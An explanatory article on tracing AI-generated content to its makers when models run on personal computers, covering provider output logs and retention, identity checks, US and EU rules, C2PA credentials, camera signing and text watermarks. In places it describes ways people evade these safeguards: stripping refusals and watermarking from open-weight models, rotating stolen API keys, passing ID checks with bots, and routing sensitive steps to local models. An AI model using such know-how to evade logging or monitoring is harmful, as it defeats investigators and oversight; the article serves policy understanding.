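# Tracing AI outputs when the model runs on a personal computer

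## What it takes to trace an AI output to a person

Tracing an AI output means working back from content such as an email, a picture or a voice recording to the person who used AI to make it. The ability to do this rests on records or on marks in the content, and it depends heavily on where the system ran. Most people use AI through a company's website or app, and the company can record who asked for what. But capable systems now also run on personal computers with no company involved, so most of those records are never made. Gun regulators face a similar gap with homemade firearms that have no serial numbers.

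### Weights, and where a model runs

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a file containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a news report from May 2026, compares weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Image and voice generators differ in design, but they also consist of weights.

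To run a model, software loads the weights into a computer's memory and converts the user's request into numbers. It combines those numbers with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It then picks a fragment, adds it to the answer, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. None of this needs the internet, so anyone who has the weights and a computer with enough memory to hold them can run the model alone.

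With a hosted model, the developer or another company keeps the weights on its own servers. Users reach the model through an account, and every request and answer passes through those servers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for download, usually on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also defines open-weight models this way in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and adds that people who download the weights can customise the model. Local generation means running the model on a machine the user controls, with no outside service. The developer then can't see how the model is used. NPR reported that this makes it hard for anyone to build a full picture of what people do with open-weight models.

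However, open-weight models do not always run locally. Any company can download one and offer it as a hosted service, and many do. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on a release by the Chinese firm Alibaba, points out that some of these hosts retain no customer data, so customers can choose a host by its privacy terms. Such a host has the customer's account, and perhaps a payment record, but no record of what the customer generated. Most of the difficulty in tracing comes from missing records, and local generation leaves the fewest records.

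### Three questions inside the word "tracing"

Tracing an AI output can mean any of three things. Detection establishes that AI made the content, model attribution establishes which model made it, and user attribution establishes which person had it made.

Detection tools search the content for statistical patterns typical of AI, or for a watermark, a hidden signal that a developer deliberately placed there. Model attribution also relies on the content, but looks for patterns or marks peculiar to one model. User attribution nearly always needs evidence from outside the content, such as an account record, a seized computer, a payment or a witness, because a paragraph of text does not contain its author's name, and a model that thousands of people run produces the same kind of paragraph for all of them.

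Answering one question therefore does not answer the next. Suppose an analyst proves that a particular open-weight model wrote a threatening letter, and a million people have downloaded that model. The proof narrows the suspects to those million people and anyone they gave a copy to. Identifying a hosted model would help far more, because the police would know which company to approach, and that company may be able to match the letter to a single account. Model attribution helps find a person mainly when someone keeps records of who used the model.

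Police can identify the sender of a fraudulent email from a bank account or a phone number without ever learning whether AI wrote it. Tracing an output to a person therefore does not require detecting that AI made it, although public discussion of AI misuse centres on whether people can still tell machine-made content from the real thing.

Victims and investigators mostly need to identify a person. Police need someone to arrest, a court needs a defendant, and a victim who wants money back or wants harassment to stop needs to know who is responsible. Knowing which model produced a message doesn't directly help with any of this. But for a woman whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video, or a politician whose voice appears in a fabricated recording, proof that it is fake is very valuable even if nobody finds the maker. Developers and regulators have their own reasons to care which model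 produced an output.

Tracing also differs from prevention, which acts before or during generation. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or close an account. Tracing happens afterwards and matters most when prevention has failed, as it has on hosted services. NPR noted that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and make sexual deepfakes of children despite the safeguards. In those cases, the company may still have a record of the account. Users of open-weight models can permanently remove the refusals, and no company then has such a record, so moving to a local machine weakens both prevention and tracing.

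One case in the same report illustrates how misuse of a local model can come to light. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors extremist groups, found a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. It is unclear whether the claim was true. The researchers had only the chat room post to go on, with no lead from the model, and any attempt to find the person would start from the chat service's records.

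### What a personal computer can run

This would matter much less if home computers could run only weak models. Memory limits the size of model they can run, and *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that limit for gaming graphics cards. The card must hold the model's weights, a working store that grows with the length of the conversation, and about 2 gibibytes for the software (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Rounding the weights, known as quantization, reduces each parameter from two bytes to about 0.54. A model with 27 billion parameters then just fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 22.4 gibibytes. The weights take 13.6, a conversation of about 8,000 word fragments takes 6.6, and the software takes 2. The newer RTX 5090, which sells for under $2,500, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. Long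 reasoning needs a larger working store, so these model sizes are upper estimates for the hardest tasks.

Epoch then compared the best open models under those limits with the best models of any kind. The small models trailed by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, by a little over 7 months on two sets of difficult exam questions, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model running on one gaming card could therefore match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of the size of this problem for open models in general. They trailed by roughly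 4 to 6 months on 9 public benchmarks, but by roughly 8 to 10 months on 8 private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

Later results suggest that consumer hardware has kept up. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that two models small enough to run on a MacBook after quantization, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on its index. Gemma 4 came out about eight months after GPT-5, which is within Epoch's range. The comparison slightly favors the small models because it used GPT-5 at medium and low effort. They were also much worse at recalling facts and avoiding invented ones, scoring -42 and -45 on a test where GPT-5 scored -10.

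In August 2026 a newer model of the same size went further. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and came one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison has since run it on a laptop. By late November the index had switched to a different set of tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page gives the model a score of 20. The two scores are on different scales, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse.

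Laptops show the same trend. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model hub Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, but the best model's score rose from 10 to 47 on the same version of the index. Qwen3.6 27B, which scores one point lower, takes up only 15 gigabytes, so a much less expensive laptop can run it. According to the article, quantization typically lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points.

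Another Epoch figure, often cited beside the first, compares open-weight models of any size with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. The largest of these models do not fit on a home computer. At Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter, the 753-billion-parameter model that Willison mentions needs about 400 gigabytes for its weights alone, more than three times the memory of that top MacBook.

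The difference in size matters for tracing because someone who wants the strongest open model will usually have to rent servers or use a host. That makes them a company's paying customer, even if the company keeps no copy of the output. The untraceable option is to run the smaller model, which is some months further behind, on their own machine.

For many kinds of misuse, it makes no difference that local models are some months behind. A paper quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) tested more than 20 local models on a million real chat and reasoning requests, each a single question and answer, and found that local models could successfully answer 88.7% of them. Writing a plausible email is easy by that standard, but the lag may still matter for harder requests, such as finding a new flaw in a web browser.

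### One fraudulent message, made twice

In a common type of fraud, an employee in a company's accounts department receives an email that appears to come from the finance director and asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. The employee pays, and the company loses the money. If an AI model wrote the email, the fraudster could have used an account with a hosted service, or could have downloaded an open-weight model and generated the same words on a laptop disconnected from the internet.

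| Step | Hosted account | Offline laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Sign-up details, login times and network addresses, perhaps a payment card or an identity check | Perhaps a download entry at the model hub and a connection record at the internet provider; the model file on the laptop |
| Writing the message | The provider's output log, with the request, the answer and the time | No outside record; perhaps a chat history on the laptop |
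| The finished text | Perhaps a watermark, if the provider adds one | Perhaps a watermark, if the model adds one and the user leaves it in |
| Sending it | Email account, message headers, the mail provider's logs | The same |
| Collecting the money | Bank records of the receiving account | The same |

The last two rows are identical, and an investigator starts with them because the victim has the email and the payment details. If the fraudster was careless in sending the email or moving the money, the case may end with an arrest however the text was produced. Local generation hides how the message was produced, but not how it was sent or how the money moved.

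The upper rows become important when the lower ones don't identify the fraudster, for instance because the email account carries a false name and the bank account belongs to someone who lent it out for a fee. In the hosted version, investigators who can work out or guess which service the fraudster used can then ask the provider to search its logs for the text of the email, and a match leads to an account that nobody had suspected. The fraudster's prompt may also be incriminating, since asking a chatbot to imitate a named finance director is hard to explain away.

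If someone wrote the email with a model on a laptop, no provider has a log of it. The hub's download record, if the hub kept one, shows only that someone at a certain network address downloaded a popular file on a certain day. It doesn't link that person to the email. If the user got the file from a friend on a memory stick, the user has no download record at all. The best evidence is the model file and any saved chats on the laptop, which can be as damning as a provider's log. But the police have to find the laptop first, so they must already have a suspect. A provider's log can identify a suspect when the police have none, provided that the company kept the log and the name on the account is real.

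## Output logs and customer identity checks

The provider's own rules mostly determine whether a log still exists when the police ask for it and how far they can trust the name on the account.

### From a request to a name

Every request to a hosted model comes with proof of which customer sent it. In a chat app, the proof is the user's login. A business whose software calls the model through an API (a channel that lets one program use another) sends an API key, a long secret code that the provider issued. The provider checks the login or key before answering because it needs to know whose plan to charge, so billing already connects requests to accounts. The provider also receives the network address that the request came from. If it stores the prompt and answer with the account and time, it has an output log.

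The account must still be linked to a person, using the email address or phone number from the sign-up, the payment card, and the network addresses of past logins. OpenAI's developer documentation separates account and billing information from customer content, meaning prompts and answers, and the company's strictest privacy setting removes only the content. A provider may therefore still know who a customer was after deleting that customer's content.

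After the provider matches a fraudulent email to an account in its log, investigators would ask the bank who holds the card on the account and the internet company who was assigned the network addresses. Each company will normally want a legal demand first, which in the United States usually means a subpoena for basic account details and a search warrant for the text of conversations. Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on the government data requests it receives.

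One false identifying detail can stop the search for a user. A VPN, a service that routes traffic through another company's computers, replaces the user's network address with its own. A stolen card or a borrowed phone number leads to the wrong person.

### How long providers keep the text

The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and two Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. They are company policies that apply to customers through their contracts.

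| Service | Prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm |
| OpenAI API with Zero Data Retention | No storage in the abuse logs | Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Claude consumer accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
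| Anthropic API, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; none under a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic's strongest models | 30 days, including for most zero-retention customers | Eligible businesses under a newer arrangement, described below |

Thirty days is short for a fraud investigation. A company that discovers a false supplier at its quarterly audit may contact the provider after the default log has been deleted. A flag would extend Anthropic's retention period to two years, but a classifier may well miss an email asking for an urgent payment because it looks like ordinary office work.

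Courts can also require companies to keep logs for longer. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted until September. The order did not affect customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI stored none of their outputs.

Zero retention exists because banks, hospitals and law firms are often not allowed to leave confidential material with a supplier. OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that it does not cover people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A fraudster with a personal ChatGPT account therefore can't choose it. Tracing is harder when the maker of an app has zero retention and serves thousands of users of its own, because OpenAI can identify the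 app company but only that company could identify the user.

In 2026 the two companies changed these arrangements for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for its Mythos-class models from June 9, including for customers who reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. A user may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and each may look harmless on its own.

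OpenAI responded differently to the same concern. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) introduced a system that keeps the text on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under a key that only the customer has. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of a problem but not the text.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which the customer can store the log in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the log, and the alerts go to the customer. Eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system is ready.

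Under these designs, the provider could not read the log, so police with a suspicious text would have to take it to the customer. That is workable when the customer is a bank investigating one of its employees, but much less useful when the customer is the suspect.

### What account records have led to

Both companies publish reports on misuse they have stopped, and these are the best public evidence that account records can help identify people. The companies choose which cases to publish, and the reports usually end with a ban, so outsiders cannot calculate how often investigations succeed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's team works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows".

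Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, used Claude against roughly fifty organisations, including several government agencies. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, and knew that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case study does not explain how Anthropic learned this, but people do use chatbots for job applications, and an account in regular use can contain a lot of information about its owner beyond the misconduct.

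In another investigation, Anthropic found one account that had mass-produced at least 8,913 political articles in some 20 languages for about 70 fake news websites. The sites looked independent, but their owner had registered the domains within ten weeks of each other and run them on shared hosting. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not establish which clients had paid for the articles.

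The investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a third operation, which spread pro-Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then found and removed the account of a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui. INPACT also confirmed who was involved.

OpenAI's cases show a similar range. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused the user's request for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports that the user pasted in described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and local use of open-weight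 models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it found the campaign's hashtag on several websites.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported bans on two groups of accounts whose users had used VPNs to hide their locations. OpenAI learned more about both groups from their text than from their network addresses. It judged from prompts and uploaded documents that one group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It could not establish which institution the other group belonged to.

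Most of these investigations started from a suspicious account and worked outwards. Police with a fraudulent email need to start from the text and search for the account that generated it. OpenAI's June report contains some evidence that this also works. The company could tell that certain posts on X came from its models, and that a related set of accounts had apparently posted nothing its models had written. It must have had some way to compare public posts with its own records, but it did not publish the method.

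Stolen credentials are the most serious weakness. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The logs then list the attacker's prompts under the key owner's name, so an investigator who relied on the account name alone would accuse the wrong organisation.

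### What providers ask of their customers

An output log is less useful for tracing if the name on the account is false, and know-your-customer checks are meant to make that name reliable. The law has long required banks to verify their customers, but AI companies have mostly introduced checks voluntarily, and have made them stricter for stronger models.

Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (April 2025) that organisations might need to submit a government-issued ID to use some of OpenAI's advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now also describes business checks that ask for a company's legal name, address and tax identifier. Ordinary users face fewer checks, though OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company may occasionally ask them for a copy of an ID.

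The strictest checks apply to models that are good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's shift in April from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who may use their sensitive abilities. Individuals seeking this access, under a programme now called Daybreak, go through a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the account holder is present. The key makes a verified account harder to steal, which an ID check cannot do. OpenAI turns down applicants under 18. Organisations apply separately, and for its GPT-6 Cyber model OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

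Anthropic limits who can use its Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, while anyone can buy Fable 5.1. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported in June that the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol needed US government clearance, after a request from the Trump administration.

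Criminals already know how to defeat identity checks outside the AI industry. One group in Anthropic's September report used bots to pass the sign-up checks of currency exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later. It also built fake verification pages that took victims through a real identity check while the group captured their documents and verified sessions. False accounts get past AI companies too. A news report carried by the radio station WDEZ says that Anthropic linked more than 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent to operators connected with Alibaba, who allegedly used them to copy Claude's abilities.

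### The US proposal for cloud companies

These company policies don't reach someone who rents computers and runs a model there. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered some of these customers by requiring cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) gave the purpose as preventing the use of US services against US interests, particularly in cyberattacks. The rule would have bound US providers of rented computing infrastructure and, through them, their foreign resellers, but not companies that make AI models or anyone who sells computers.

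Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that when a foreign customer opens an account, the provider would have to verify the identity of the customer and of any beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The provider would have to file a report only when a foreign person used its machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. A foreign customer who rented a machine to run an existing open-weight model would therefore have to show identification, but the provider would not have to file a report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the commerce secretary could forbid or restrict dealings with particular foreign customers or countries.

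Comments closed in April 2024, and companies would have a year to comply once the rule was final, according to Mondaq. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. According to National Law Review, the proposal rested on Trump's January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they came from the 2021 order, but they would not bind companies until the department issued a final rule.

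### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, mark exams or help the police evaluate evidence. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

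The logs are mainly meant to help people find faults and monitor how a system behaves. They come closest to identifying a user in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must record who checked the result. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses above.

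Writing emails is not a high-risk use, so these articles would not require a log of the fraudulent message in either version of the example. The hosted provider's log exists because the company chose to keep one. (China's labelling rules oblige services to keep logs when they supply unlabelled content at a user's request.)

The Act can still require a log where no outside service is involved. If a company screens job applicants with an open-weight model on its own server, the company must record and store the logs, and it may count as the system's provider as well as its deployer. The Act can impose these duties because the company is a known organisation with premises, staff and something to lose. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

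### Why local generation leaves no log, and five harder cases

A provider can log a model's outputs because users reach the model through the provider, and users can't delete what the provider stores. When the model runs locally, there is no intermediary, so the only record is a chat history that the user can switch off or delete. Many setups fall between a hosted account and an offline laptop, and for these it matters who can see the text.

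Someone who wants to run a model too large for a home computer can rent a machine with a graphics processor by the hour and load the weights onto it. The cloud company has the customer's account, payment details, network addresses and rental times, but it ordinarily doesn't record what the customer's software reads and writes. It therefore can't tell investigators which account produced a given text. If investigators already have a suspect, the rental records can support the case. The Commerce proposal would make the names on foreign customers' accounts more reliable, but it would not add any record of the text.

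When a third-party host runs an open-weight model, the host can log outputs, but whether it does depends on its privacy terms. The model's developer usually can't require the host to retain data. The developer of a closed model can, even when another company serves the model. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to customers who have not agreed to share data with the model's provider.

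A program on a laptop might use a small local model to draft, translate and sort, and send only the hardest questions to a hosted model. The provider's log then contains only those questions, and a careful user would send only fragments that look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described people using several models at once, including a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. But users are often careless about what they send. The official in the Takaichi case seems to have relied on other tools for the campaign itself, but exposed it by asking ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

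When a model runs locally on an employer's managed laptop, the employer's IT department still controls the machine. It can decide which programs staff may install, and it can install monitoring software that records files, programs and sometimes the screen. The employee usually can't remove this software without administrator rights. If it captures prompts or saved chats, the employer holds a log of them. The employer is then an intermediary, even though the model runs locally, because it owns the computer. An employee can avoid this by using a private laptop at home.

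Apple and Google build small language models into the operating systems of many of their phones, and Microsoft does the same with some Windows PCs. Each company controls the system software and could in principle make it keep a record of the model's use. Apple also sends harder requests to its own servers, which it designed not to store users' data. Users can export a report of those requests from their phones, but Apple keeps no copy. If a company started logging prompts, a PC user could avoid it by installing a different program and another model. That would be much harder on a phone that accepts only approved apps.

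### Logging on the user's own machine

To close the gap, a legislator could require programs that run models to keep a log on the user's computer. The closest existing example is Anthropic's arrangement for large companies, in which the customer stores the log under its own encryption keys and Anthropic runs the checks. This works because Anthropic still has the weights and can refuse to serve a customer who will not accept some form of monitoring. The publisher of an open-weight model loses that power when it releases the weights.

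How useful the log would be depends on who holds it. If the user holds it, it is no more useful than a saved chat history, which police can read only once they have a suspect. If the program sends a copy to its maker or to a public body, investigators could search the log by text, as they can with a hosted provider. But the program would then need an internet connection, and the maker or public body would be collecting the private writing of everyone who runs a model at home. A compromise would keep the log on the machine, encrypted under a key that a court could release. This would protect the contents better, but police would still need a suspect before they could read the log.

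The larger obstacle is that the owner controls the machine. Many people run local models with llama.cpp, whose source code is public. Anyone with modest programming skills, or an AI coding tool, could delete a logging function from it. Others could download the altered version or keep using one from before logging was added, and the model's weights would work with either. To prevent this, the operating system or the chip would have to block any program that runs a model without keeping a log. That would require locking down personal computers like games consoles and checking every program that multiplies large tables of numbers, since running a model consists mostly of such multiplication.

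A mandatory log would mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some run a model locally so that they can ask about an illness, a divorce or an employer without leaving a record. The log would create that record, and a thief, a violent partner or malicious software could get at it. Microsoft faced this objection in 2024 over Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so that the owner can search past activity. Security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the collection, and Microsoft delayed the feature and made it optional. Apple faced a related objection to its 2021 plan to have iPhones check photos against known child abuse images before upload. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

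A mandatory output log would mainly catch people who don't bother to disable it, since a fraudster who planned ahead would remove it before writing the first email. The people it caught would also be the most likely to have left their chat history on, so police who seized the laptop would probably find the conversations anyway. Voluntary logs are easier to justify. A law firm or hospital that runs its own model may want to know which employee asked what, and it can keep that record without any rule for everyone else's computers.

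## Watermarks and provenance metadata on locally generated content

When someone generates content locally and keeps no log, investigators have only the content and the traces of sending it. Developers can make the content carry information by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a signal in the words or pixels. Engineers developed both methods mainly for companies that control the generating software, and both get weaker when the user controls it.

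### Signed provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is information stored with a file about how the file was made. Any program can write false metadata, so the useful kind carries a digital signature. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

A white paper from C2PA (2025) explains the group's provenance record, the Content Credential. It starts with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that a program created it or that someone edited it. A claim ties the assertions to the signer, and a signature seals the record. Every credential must list the actions behind the file and include a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the file changes, even by one pixel, the hash no longer matches and the credential fails the check. A credential also labels any action an AI system performed, and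 it can include the prompt.

The software or device that made the file signs the credential with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signer adds an X.509 certificate to show whose key it is, the same kind that websites use to prove their identity to a browser. A certification authority issues the certificate, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. The certificate also records how well the product met C2PA's security requirements.

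C2PA's *Content Credentials* technical specification bases trust on the identity of the signer, normally the company behind the tool. Suppose a hosted image generator signs its pictures and a reporter checks one. She learns that the company's software signed the picture and labelled it as AI-generated, and that nobody has changed it since. If the signer added a trusted timestamp, she also knows a date by which the picture existed. She doesn't learn who typed the prompt, because the core standard leaves out personal identity, although extensions can add it. She also can't tell whether the statements in the credential are true. But she knows which company to ask, and that company may have an output log.

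A missing C2PA credential is not evidence of where an image came from. Signing is optional, most cameras and programs have never done it, and C2PA's explainer acknowledges that people can remove the metadata. The explainer's answer to whether people should distrust unsigned media is "Maybe". C2PA's partial remedy for lost metadata is a "soft binding", a watermark or a fingerprint of the image that lets software find a copy of the credential in online storage. This works only if somebody stored a copy there.

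Local programs could sign their output too, and the standard even allows them to sign offline and add the timestamp later. The difficulty is protecting the private key. If the program keeps the key on the user's computer, the user can probably extract it, especially when the source code is public, and could then sign a fabricated photograph as genuine. If the program instead has a company's server sign each file, the process depends on that company again and generation is no longer private. *Getting a signing certificate*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for software developers, tells them never to share private keys through insecure channels, and a key inside a free download is available to everyone. Credentials on local output also depend on the user's cooperation, because a user who doesn't want a credential can choose a program that never writes one.

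Provenance metadata would do little to help trace the fraudulent email described earlier, even if the fraudster's program added it, because pasting the text into a message leaves the metadata behind.

### Signing real photographs instead

Camera makers sign authentic pictures instead of marking AI-generated ones, so that people can prove a photograph is real. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) traces the idea back about fifteen years, to when Gregory and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began building such tools, partly because people were dismissing genuine footage from Syria as fake.

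According to its *Camera Authenticity Solution* page, Sony's system signs still photographs at capture but did not cover video as of December 2026. Canon (2026) began offering a similar system for two camera models to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May. Google's Pixel phones also write C2PA credentials.

Apple introduced its version, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Each camera sensor generates its own key pair on the production line and never releases the private key. When the owner switches on the mode, the camera restarts in a state where the sensor can't alter pixels. The sensor signs the raw data together with the earliest time at which the picture could have been taken, and the phone's security chip signs settings such as zoom and exposure. A timestamp soon afterwards sets the latest possible time. If the owner later wants to use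 the picture as evidence, Apple's servers check the signatures, convert the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so it doesn't reveal whose phone took the picture.

A known weakness of cameras that sign their photographs is that they will correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. Sony's system checks whether the subject was three-dimensional. Apple runs its own fraud analysis on the sensor data, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens.

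The second is a flaw in the camera itself. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, and within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could put valid signatures on images it should not have signed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a fault on September 4 and suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company then cancelled every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

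Camera signing helps someone who has the signed original. A photographer accused of faking a picture can produce it, and a person in a doctored photograph may be able to do the same if the unaltered picture came from a signing camera. Signing does much less for someone shown in a wholly invented image, because no original exists, and a missing signature is not evidence of fakery while nearly all genuine photographs also lack one.

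### A watermark added while the model picks words

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so unlike metadata it survives copying and pasting. The best-known scheme (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) adds the pattern while the model is writing. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes how that scheme works.

At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The generating software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to sort the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into marked and unmarked tokens, with a fraction γ (gamma) marked. It adds a small bonus to the marked tokens' scores, then picks the next token as usual. Because the sorting changes with the preceding tokens, no single word is always favored, and a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can repeat the sorting at each position and count how many of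 the chosen tokens were marked.

The detector then calculates how far that count is above what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number of marked ones. Suppose the text has 200 tokens and the rule marks a quarter of the vocabulary. Text from any other source would contain about 0.25 × 200 = 50 marked tokens, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × 200), or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, then z is (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one text in a billion, provided the text doesn't repeat itself much, since each repeated phrase counts the same chance matches again.

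The test is weaker on short texts because z grows with the square root of the length. If 45% of the tokens are marked, as in the example, z is 6.5 for 200 tokens, 3.3 for 50 and 2.3 for 25. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts has a threshold of about z = 2.33, so it would just miss the 25-token text. A larger bonus makes the watermark stronger but the writing worse. Where only one token makes sense, as in a quotation or a phone number, the software can add almost no watermark.

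The model's weights produce a score for each possible next word, and the surrounding software then adds the watermark by giving some words a bonus. On a hosted service, the company runs that software and the customer can't alter it. A person who runs the model locally can choose software that leaves out the watermarking step. The same applies to SynthID, Google's text watermark, and to every other scheme that works during word selection.

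### Watermarks in the weights

To watermark locally generated text, a developer has to build the watermark into the model's weights before releasing them, so that any program that runs the model produces marked text. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and they judge them by the true-positive rate (the share of marked texts that the detector catches) at a fixed false-positive rate.

*GaussMark* (2025) introduced one of the simplest watermarks built into a model's weights. The developer draws a long list of small random numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), keeps the list as a secret key, and adds the numbers to a chosen part of the weights. Changes this small cause little loss of quality. To test a text, the developer takes the original model and calculates how each of those weights would have to shift to make the text more probable. If the marked model wrote the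 text, the shifts tend to line up with the secret numbers. If it didn't, any alignment is due to chance, and the score that measures it follows a standard normal distribution, as z roughly does in the word-picking scheme. The developer can therefore choose the false-positive rate in advance.

Larger random numbers make a GaussMark watermark easier to detect but damage the writing. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with a light GaussMark and trains the model further, rewarding it when its text scores higher on the GaussMark test. The training objective also keeps the writing close to human text or to the output of a stronger model.

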